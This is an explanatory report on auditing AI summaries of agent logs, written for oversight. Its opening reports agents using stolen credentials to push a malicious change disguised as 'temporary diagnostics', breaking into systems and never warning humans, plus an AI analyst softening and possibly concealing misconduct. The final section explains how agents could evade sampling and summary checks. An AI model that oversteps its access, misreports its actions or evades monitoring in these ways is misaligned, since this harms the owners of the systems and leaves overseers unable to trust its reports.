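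Even so, the investigators took some time to notice the two errors mentioned earlier, the data missing from a draft figure and the invented differences between two datasets. A third error was harder to recognize. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and had labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, since other agents had approved the change and the one that proposed it might have believed that the repository's owner had too.

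METR found no outright lie in either account. A fact-coverage score might not have revealed the problem, because a summary can list everything an agent did and still give the reader the wrong idea of how serious it was. The second analyst didn't work as a check on the first because it made the same kind of excuse.

### Three reasons for caution

METR gives three reasons to treat the analysis with caution, one of which is that the analysts probably made other errors that nobody caught. The investigators found some errors only after a delay, and they could not check most of the work.

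The summaries may also be biased. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators worry that its choice of anecdotes made the agents' reasoning look too innocent, or their teamwork too impressive. Unlike random errors, this bias would not average out over more transcripts, and the investigators can't easily correct for it because they formed their impressions from the same summaries.

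The most serious concern is that the AI analysts may have deliberately deceived the investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and it may have had its own aims when it summarized the evidence, as in the theory of cheap talk. The investigators noticed no lies, but they are not confident they would have detected any.

### What OpenAI removed or had reworded

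The published report went through another stage of selection. The agreement let OpenAI redact any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases and the words whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out one passage because they understood it too poorly to paraphrase without appearing more certain than they were.

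A paraphrase can keep the point of a passage but lose the evidence for it. Someone who reads an agent's own words can judge whether it was excited, hesitant or joking, but a paraphrase gives the investigators' interpretation of those words.

As a second check on coverage, the investigators estimated how much of the agents' activity the resets had erased. Their calculation gave 7.5 percent, but they believe this is too high and put the figure at 3 to 4 percent. OpenAI also redacted the investigators' reasons for lowering the estimate, so readers can't check the adjustment. The lower figure has some support because it agrees with the message tracing.

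METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Outsiders have to take the investigators' word for this, but the statement is useful because the people making it saw the unredacted material and can be held to it.

### The dispute over the method

Critics made two main objections. The first is that the investigators analysed the misconduct with a model that had taken part in it. Sloan imagines a deceptive model that reads 1.2 million messages by related models and reports nothing wrong. Cotra conceded much of this in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, saying that the method was "completely not robust" to an analyst that tried to hide the most concerning findings.

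The second objection is that OpenAI restricted the investigation too much. It set the dates, and the agreement limited the work to seven questions. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but neither was in scope. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators could not run it. Some critics also argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

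The investigators reply to the first objection that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. They believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no one had that much time. On access, they note that OpenAI invited them back twice, provided much more data at their request and answered their questions openly. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

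The reply shows that AI had to do most of the reading, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol had to do all of it. If OpenAI had allowed it, a model from another company could have reread a random sample of the transcripts, and people could have concentrated on the passages where the two models disagreed. The investigators could also have inserted known acts of deception into copies of some transcripts to see how many the analysts reported and how they described them. Either test would have helped measure errors and bias, but neither would have ruled out a deceptive analyst, which might recognize the planted acts or have the same aims as the other model.

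The analysts reported misconduct by hundreds of agents, including other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence that they weren't concealing misconduct wholesale. It is weaker evidence that they weren't selectively softening what they reported, as the account of the malicious code change shows.

More access would have helped with the second objection, but it would also have meant more to read. Greenblatt argues that the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than the help that better models provide. The analysts were about as capable as the agents in the incident, but the incident was still not easy to understand. He adds that these agents at least reasoned in ordinary language, which future agents may not do.

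### Which conclusions rest on counts

The conclusions of the investigation differ in how much they depend on the analysts' judgement.

| Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files | A program's count of entries on the board |
| About 1,200 agents used the board | A text search of the transcripts |
| The transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of board activity | A search for the writers of 100 random messages |
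| About 700 agents joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts |
| Most attackers wanted to learn about the scoring | The analysts' reading of the agents' reasoning |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | The analysts' searches and summaries |

The first three conclusions rest on counts that anyone with the data could repeat. The counts still depend partly on the analysts' choices, since AI agents wrote most of the search patterns for sorting messages and the investigators did not check every detail. But an error in a search pattern stays the same each time the program runs, so a person can find and fix it.

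The figure of 700 is also a count, but of a model's judgements, so it depends on what the model considered part of the attack, which included preparatory steps such as looking for passwords. People could check a random sample of the flagged transcripts to estimate how many of the 700 belong in the count. Finding agents that the model missed would be much harder, because someone would have to read transcripts with no flagged passage to start from.

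The conclusions about motives are based on summaries, supported by quotations. A quotation can prove that one agent knew the attack was outside its task, but because the analysts selected the passages, readers cannot tell from them how common that reasoning was.

Omissions are most likely to undermine conclusions that something did not happen. The search for agents that considered warning people returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents gave a warning. People could rule out the false positives by reading the ten passages, but that would not reveal a warning the search had missed. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), an Axios news summary, reports this result under the heading "Nobody told the humans". The text below the heading attributes the finding to the investigators, but someone who reads only the heading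 will take it as certain.

The same weakness affects the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people, which is probably the one an overseer would most want to rely on. METR cautions that its searches could have missed much clearer cases, especially if there were only a few. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that they were still running their own search for severe deception, which had found nothing notable so far.

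## Statistics: bounding what no reviewer sees

In the running example, suppose the summarizer flags 300 of the 10,000 records. Reviewers read those 300, find that 90 contain a serious act, and leave the other 9,700 closed. Ten of the closed records also contain a serious act, but nobody knows it. Reviewers can put an upper limit on that number without trusting the summarizer by reading a random sample of the closed records.

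### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the closed records contains a serious act, a random record is innocent with probability 1 − p, and n random records are all innocent with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who finds nothing can rule out every value of p that would make a clean sample less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

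The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Its limit holds with 95 percent confidence, meaning that if the true share were higher, fewer than 1 sample in 20 would be clean. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, medical researchers have discussed the rule since 1975, and regulators tell companies to use it for side effects that no trial participant had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels; at 99 percent, the 3 becomes 4.6.

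A clean sample of 300 therefore limits the share to about 1 percent, or 96 of the 9,700 closed records. This is a weak guarantee because the reviewers have found 90 serious acts, so the summarizer could still have missed more than half of the total.

For tighter limits it is easier to count acts. If K serious acts remain among N closed records and reviewers read n of them, each act escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all K escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^K. To claim that at most five remain, the reviewers must rule out six:

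(1 − n/9,700)⁶ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,800.

To show that the summarizer missed nothing, reviewers must rule out even a single missed act, which takes about 9,200 readings, or 95 percent of the closed records. Showing that it missed at most five takes 4,100 units, including the 300 flagged records. Five missed acts would add 5,000 units, for a total of 9,100, only slightly below the 10,000 units for reading everything.

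These figures also assume that the sample contains no serious acts. A single one in the sample of 300 would raise the limit from 96 to about 150. If there are 10 serious acts among the closed records, a sample of 300 will miss all of them about 73 percent of the time, but a sample of 3,800 will do so less than 1 percent of the time. An organisation can therefore get a strict guarantee only if its summarizer is already nearly perfect.

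### Readers who miss things

So far, reading a record has always revealed the act. If readers recognize a serious act only with probability s, it escapes with probability 1 − s·n/N, and every limit gets worse:

| Serious acts that readers recognize | Limit after a clean sample of 300 | Readings for "at most five" | Readings for "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 3,800 | 9,200 |
| 90% | 107 | 4,200 | impossible |
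| 80% | 120 | 4,800 | impossible |
| 50% | 193 | 7,600 | impossible |

The last column is impossible below 95 percent because a reader could open all 9,700 records and still miss a lone act too often. A second reader helps if the two make independent mistakes. Two such readers who each recognize 80 percent of serious acts would together recognize 96 percent.

Real readers can be much worse than this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite a study of legal reviewers who missed between 20 and 75 percent of the relevant documents. If reviewers missed 75 percent of serious acts and found none in a sample of 300, there could still be up to about 390 overall. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

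### Sampling records instead of summaries

Sampling the summaries of the 9,700 closed records would be much quicker. But a clean sample would put an upper bound only on the number of summaries that mention a serious act, so a summarizer that always wrote "nothing serious" would pass.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, warns against the same mistake. An auditor can't discover missing entries by sampling the entries in the accounts. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the books. Reviewers looking for omissions in a summary of AI agents' work can likewise start from the full record. If the record itself may be incomplete, they can start from an independent source, for example by drawing deletions at random from a server log and looking for each one in the agents' records.

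Sometimes a sampled record is unreadable or cut short. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether counting such items as errors would change their conclusion. If 3 of the 300 sampled records broke off early, counting them as serious would raise the limit from 96 to about 250. Leaving them out would hide this uncertainty, and an agent that wanted to conceal an act could benefit from a damaged record.

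Single records are also the wrong unit to sample for misconduct that spans several. If one agent saves a password and another uses it a week later, a sample of 300 records has only about a 0.1 percent chance of containing both. Sampling whole projects gives readers a chance to connect the two, although each project takes much longer to read.

### How lawyers test what they discard

Lawyers have more experience with this problem than anyone who oversees AI agents. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents covered by the other side's requests, called *responsive* documents. Large companies have too many documents to read, so a program learns from lawyers' decisions about some of them and predicts which of the rest are responsive. This process, called *technology-assisted review*, leaves many documents that nobody opens.

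The recall of such a review is the share of all responsive documents that it finds. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe a second measure, which concerns only the discarded pile:

elusion = responsive documents in the discarded pile / all documents in that pile.

An *elusion test* estimates this share from a random sample of the pile. METR traced 100 random messages for the same purpose, to find out how much a search had missed.

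Low elusion is easily mistaken for high recall. In the running example, the summarizer finds 90 of the 100 serious acts and leaves 10 among the 9,700 closed records, so recall is 90 percent and elusion is 0.1 percent. If it had found only 10 of the 100, recall would be 10 percent, but elusion would still be just 0.9 percent. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them responsive. A review that discards 900,000 documents with an elusion of 5 percent loses 45,000 responsive ones, so its recall is 55 percent.

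Even a nearly clean sample can leave much uncertain. In a 2023 patent dispute about portable neck fans, one company sampled 2,397 documents from a discarded pile of 590,706 and found two more responsive ones, according to the decision published by FindLaw. At that rate, the whole pile would contain about 490, and at 95 percent confidence it could contain as many as about 1,550. Whether that is a lot depends on how many responsive documents the company had already handed over.

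Courts therefore often ask for an estimate of recall. Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, set out a procedure for a price-fixing case against chicken producers. It draws 500 documents that the review found responsive, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the program excluded. An expert then judges all 3,000 without knowing which pile each came from. Scaling up each result to the size of its pile gives

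estimated recall = found / (found + wrongly rejected by people + wrongly excluded by the program).

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling all three piles for the same reason. Testing only the discarded pile misses documents that a person opened and misjudged, so it can overestimate recall.

Suppose reviewers in the running example apply this procedure with a sample of 1,200 closed records, and that a second look confirms their judgements of the 300 flagged ones. Each serious act in the sample stands for about eight in the pile:

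| Serious acts in the sample of 1,200 | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 92% |
| 2 | 16 | 85% |

With so few acts, finding one missed act changes the estimated recall by 7 or 8 points. The estimate of 100 percent is also uncertain, because even if a sample of 1,200 contains no missed acts, there could still be 22 outside it, which would mean a recall of 80 percent.

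### The recall that courts accept

Gilbert's order describes an estimated recall of 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review. In July 2026, the parties to an antitrust case about health insurers' payments agreed on at least 70 percent (*Joint Progress Report*, 2026). The order and the report both add that recall alone does not determine whether a review is adequate. A review that meets the threshold can be inadequate if the documents it missed are new and important, and one that falls short can be adequate if they are mostly duplicates.

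Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the recall target for a review should depend on what is at stake, and they reject the common belief that a review is complete at 75 or 80 percent. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they have an interest in flexible standards. They also give a good reason to measure recall at all, a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers searching by keyword found about 20 percent of the relevant documents while believing they were finding at least 75 percent.

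Judges disagree about how much one side may learn of the other's review. Several rulings from July 2026 show the range:

- In a case against Uber, the Federal Trade Commission asked the court to raise the required recall from 75 to 85 percent. The judge refused because the deadline was 11 days away. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that he did order Uber to hand over a random 300 of the documents that its reviewers had marked as not responsive when they first trained the program. The commission suspected that they had defined "responsive" too narrowly.
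- LinkedIn used a language model to make the final decisions about which documents were responsive. The plaintiffs wanted estimates of elusion and error rates. The court refused, as Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain, because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency.
- In a case about the administration of class-action settlements, the judge sided with the plaintiffs on transparency and on the method of validation, according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026).

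The LinkedIn ruling would be a bad model for the oversight of agents. People did check samples of the tool's decisions for LinkedIn, but the plaintiffs would have had to identify a specific deficiency before seeing any error estimates, and a deficiency is hard to show without those estimates. The Uber order avoids this circularity. It also tests whether the reviewers' idea of a serious act is too narrow. Recall cannot test this, because if their idea is too narrow, every estimate based on their judgements will be too favourable.

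The legal thresholds would be far too low for the running example. A recall of 70 percent would leave 30 serious acts unread. The loss would be 30,000 units, three times that of reading everything. With 300 flagged records, relying on the summarizer is better than reading everything only if it misses fewer than 10 acts, a recall above 90 percent.

### Testing until the sample passes

A clean sample means little if reviewers keep drawing samples until they get one. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a common practice. A team reviews documents until it seems to have found most of the relevant ones, then samples the rest. If the sample contains a relevant document, the team resumes the review and tries again later. If 96 serious acts remain, one sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance of being clean. Over ten attempts, with no real improvement in between, the chance that at least one is clean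 rises to about 40 percent.

Researchers who compile systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question, must also decide when to stop looking. Under one rule, they estimate the number of relevant studies from an initial sample and stop once they have found that many. Lewis and colleagues call this rule seriously flawed because it ignores sampling error. In the running example, an initial sample of 300 records would contain three serious acts on average. If it contained two, reviewers would estimate 67 in total and stop with a third of the serious acts still unfound. If it contained four, they would estimate 133 and read all 10,000 records without finding that many.

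Their own rule fixes the requirement in advance. Before the review starts, a separate team draws records at random until it has a set number of relevant ones, which it hides from the main team. The main team then reviews until it has found enough of them. For 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 80 percent, it must find all of 14 hidden records, 28 of 30 or 380 of 457. The first figure follows from the rule behind the clean sample, since a review with 80 percent recall would have only a 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent, chance of finding all 14.

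If 1 record in 100 is serious, a team has to read about 1,400 records to find the 14. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives an average sample size of 38,500 documents for a more precise estimate at that frequency, and describes stopping rules based on such samples as prohibitively expensive in many settings.

### Planting serious acts

Testers can avoid most of that reading by writing the serious acts themselves. They insert them into copies of ordinary records, mix these with the real ones, and count how many reach a reviewer who recognizes them. The arithmetic is the same:

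| Planted acts, all found | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | 80% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

In the running example, reviewers found 90 serious acts. If recall is at least 80 percent, the true total is at most about 112, so the summarizer missed no more than about 22. Planting fourteen acts gives roughly the same limit as reading 1,200 closed records. It also tests the whole process, from what the summarizer selects to what the reviewer notices.

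Testing with planted acts saves time, but it assumes that real acts are no harder to detect. Suppose the summarizer reports every planted act but only 60 percent of the real ones, because the testers planted obvious deletions and the agents did something subtler. Then 90 discoveries correspond to 150 serious acts, and 60 went unreported, far above the estimated limit of 22. Planting more acts of the same kind would only make the wrong limit look more certain. Reading closed records is slower, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine what the agents might have done.

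### Reading more where the risk is higher

Reviewers who read a random sample waste most of their effort on records that almost certainly contain nothing of interest. The PCAOB lets auditors examine every item that is too important to risk missing, sort the rest into groups of similar items, and sample from each group.

Suppose a simple program finds that 700 of the 9,700 closed records involve passwords or delete commands, and that 8 of the 10 missed acts are among them. With 1,000 readings to spend, reviewers could sample at random or read all 700 and sample 300 of the others:

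| | 1,000 at random | All 700 risky records and 300 others |
|---|---|---|
| Missed acts that reviewers find, on average | 1 | 8 |
| Limit on the acts still unread, if the random sample is clean | 27 | 87 |

The second plan finds eight times as many acts but supports a weaker guarantee. The limit for the 9,000 other records rests on only 300 readings, and the reviewers can't assume those records are safe just because the program classed them that way. If the organisation mainly wants to catch misconduct, it should concentrate on the risky records. If it needs to tell a board or a regulator how much misconduct could remain undetected, it has to use more of its readings on records that look harmless.

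As a compromise, reviewers can sample both groups at different rates and weight the results. They might read half of the risky records and 650 of the 9,000 others. Each act found in the first group then counts as 2, and each act in the second as about 14. The weighted total is right on average, provided that every record has some chance of selection and the reviewers know that chance. This holds even if the program sorts records poorly by risk, though the estimate is then less precise. If the other records had no chance of selection, the estimate would omit every act in them.

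### Comparing two summarizers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and then catching more. The share of marked fish in the second catch shows what share of the population was in the first. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works with two summarizers that read the same records.

Suppose reviewers confirm 60 serious acts among those that the first summarizer flagged and 50 among those that the second flagged, with 40 in common. The second summarizer found 40 of the first one's 60 acts, or two-thirds. If it also finds two-thirds of all the others, its 50 acts are two-thirds of the total:

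estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

Together the two found 70 different acts, and both missed an estimated 5 more. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 6 in either direction. This method takes the least work of these because it doesn't require planting acts or reading closed records.

It also goes wrong most easily, because it assumes that the summarizers miss acts independently. Suppose there were another 25 serious acts of a kind that neither can recognize, such as the misuse of a permission that looks valid. The three counts would not change, so the estimate would still be 75 when the true total was 100, and the summarizers would have missed 30 acts instead of 5. A milder version of the problem arises whenever some acts are easier to spot than others, because both summarizers find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

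Even different models can miss the same acts, so the estimate is better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If two summarizers overlap very little in what they report, they are probably missing a lot. Almost complete overlap may mean that both catch nearly everything or that both miss the same acts, and only a sample of closed records can distinguish these cases.

### Guaranteeing that important sentences stay in

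The methods so far measure loss after the summarizer has finished. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the length of each summary so that it probably keeps what matters. A model scores every sentence in the document for importance, and the summary consists of the sentences that score at or above a threshold q, copied verbatim.

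The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a way of turning past errors into a guarantee. The steps are as follows:

1. Someone marks the important sentences in n documents. Kuwahara and colleagues used 100.
2. For each document, a program finds the highest threshold that would still keep a share β of the marked sentences.
3. The program sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down, where α is the permitted share of failures.

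With n = 100 and α = 0.2, it picks the 20th lowest. A new document needs a threshold of its own, which nobody knows. If the new document is like the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places among them. The chance that it falls below the 20th is 20/101, or just under 20 percent. Otherwise the chosen threshold is low enough, and the summary keeps the required share. In symbols,

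P(share of important sentences kept ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof makes no assumption about how good the scores are. Bad scores only make the summaries longer.

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on collections that included earnings calls, news articles, scientific papers and conversations between doctors and patients. On average, the results matched the guarantee. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, and set to keep at least 80 percent of the important sentences in at least 80 percent of documents, the method removed between 14 and 49 percent of the text. In the earnings calls, annotators had marked only a tenth of the sentences as important, but the summaries had to retain 63 percent of all sentences to meet that target.

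Simply asking a model to keep a given share of the important information produced much shorter summaries, but on the earnings calls only 55 to 70 percent of them met the target. Having a model rewrite the guaranteed extract more concisely kept more of the important information than simply asking did, at about the same length, but the rewriting step has no guarantee.

Length is the first obstacle for agent records. Removing half of a 13-million-token record leaves more than anyone can read. The longest documents in the test averaged 216 sentences, and Kuwahara and colleagues name much longer files as a next step.

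The guarantee is also an average over documents. If it allows failure on 20 percent of records and only 1 percent are serious, the method can fail on every serious one and still meet the guarantee. Like unweighted fact coverage, it also allows a summary to keep four of five important sentences and drop the one about the deletion.

An organisation can fix both problems by calibrating only on records with serious acts, marking only the sentences that reveal the act, and setting β to 1. The guarantee would then apply to new serious records. Because the position α(n + 1) must be at least 1, the organisation needs at least 19 such records for a failure rate of 5 percent and at least 99 for 1 percent. With the minimum number, the threshold has to be low enough for the hardest record, so a single vaguely worded act could make every summary long.

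### Who decides how much is tolerable

Statistics can't determine how many missed acts are acceptable, but all of these methods need that number. Financial auditors have a procedure for setting a similar limit. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor first determines the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error an account could contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong. The auditor then projects the errors in the sample onto the whole account and compares the result with that limit. In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable misstatement for a $1 million account is $50,000. A projected error of $10,000 leaves a comfortable margin, but one close to $50,000 does not, because the true error could easily exceed the limit.

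When auditors test whether staff follow a procedure, such as approving payments, they set a tolerable rate instead. The PCAOB suggests that 5 percent or less might be reasonable if the auditor relies heavily on the procedure, and 10 percent or more if there is other evidence. Auditors can accept such rates because a payment without a signature is usually still proper. These rates would be far too high for serious acts. Five percent of the closed records is 485, and a sample of only 59 with no failures would support that limit. For AI agents, a 5 percent tolerance might be acceptable for missing source links, but not for break-ins.

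Auditors start with the harm that readers of the accounts could bear and work back to a sample size, an order worth borrowing. An organisation that could absorb a loss of 5,000 units from missed acts could tolerate five such acts and would need 3,800 readings. If it could do only 300 readings, it would have to admit that it can't rule out a loss of 96,000 units.

The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider the nature of each error and to investigate more widely when they find fraud than when they find a mistake. Similarly, if a sampled record shows an agent hiding what it did, counting that record as just one more error would understate the problem, because the agent may have altered other records in the sample.

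The organisation that runs the agents has an interest in a generous tolerance for missed events. In auditing, an outside firm decides the tolerance, and in lawsuits the opposing side negotiates it and can ask a judge to rule. Oversight of AI agents has no settled equivalent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and to allow effective human oversight, but the articles on these duties do not state how many serious events an overseer may miss. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* describes continuing controversy even in legal review over what counts as an acceptable result, and suggests that ideally a recognized body would set standards and certify tools.

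### When the agents change or try to evade the test

Reviewers can use a random sample to put an upper limit on how common bad records are in the set it came from. The limit holds even if the agents are hostile, because the reviewers choose the sample at random. This requires drawing the sample after the records are complete and can no longer be edited. If agents learn beforehand which runs reviewers will read, they can behave well in those, and if they can change a record afterwards, reviewers may find nothing wrong in it.

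The limit applies only to the records from which the sample was drawn. Suppose a clean sample in July shows that at most 1 percent of the closed records are serious, and a new version of the model replaces the old one in August. If the new version commits serious acts in 3 percent of its runs, the July sample won't reveal it. Each new batch needs its own sample, and the chance of getting at least one limit wrong grows with the number of batches. With ten batches and a 95 percent limit for each, that chance can be as high as 40 percent. Keeping it below 5 percent takes about 530 readings per batch instead of 300.

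Planted acts and conformal thresholds are more fragile because they depend on new cases resembling old ones. Conformal prediction requires the new record to be *exchangeable* with the calibration records, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change the probabilities. A new model version can break this condition by accident, and an agent that wants to avoid detection can break it deliberately. For example, the agent can describe a deletion in the same words as routine maintenance, so that the sentence scores low and drops out of the summary. The threshold was correct for agents that had no reason to write that way. Such bland wording can also lead two summarizers to omit the same act, so that their agreement is mistaken for completeness.
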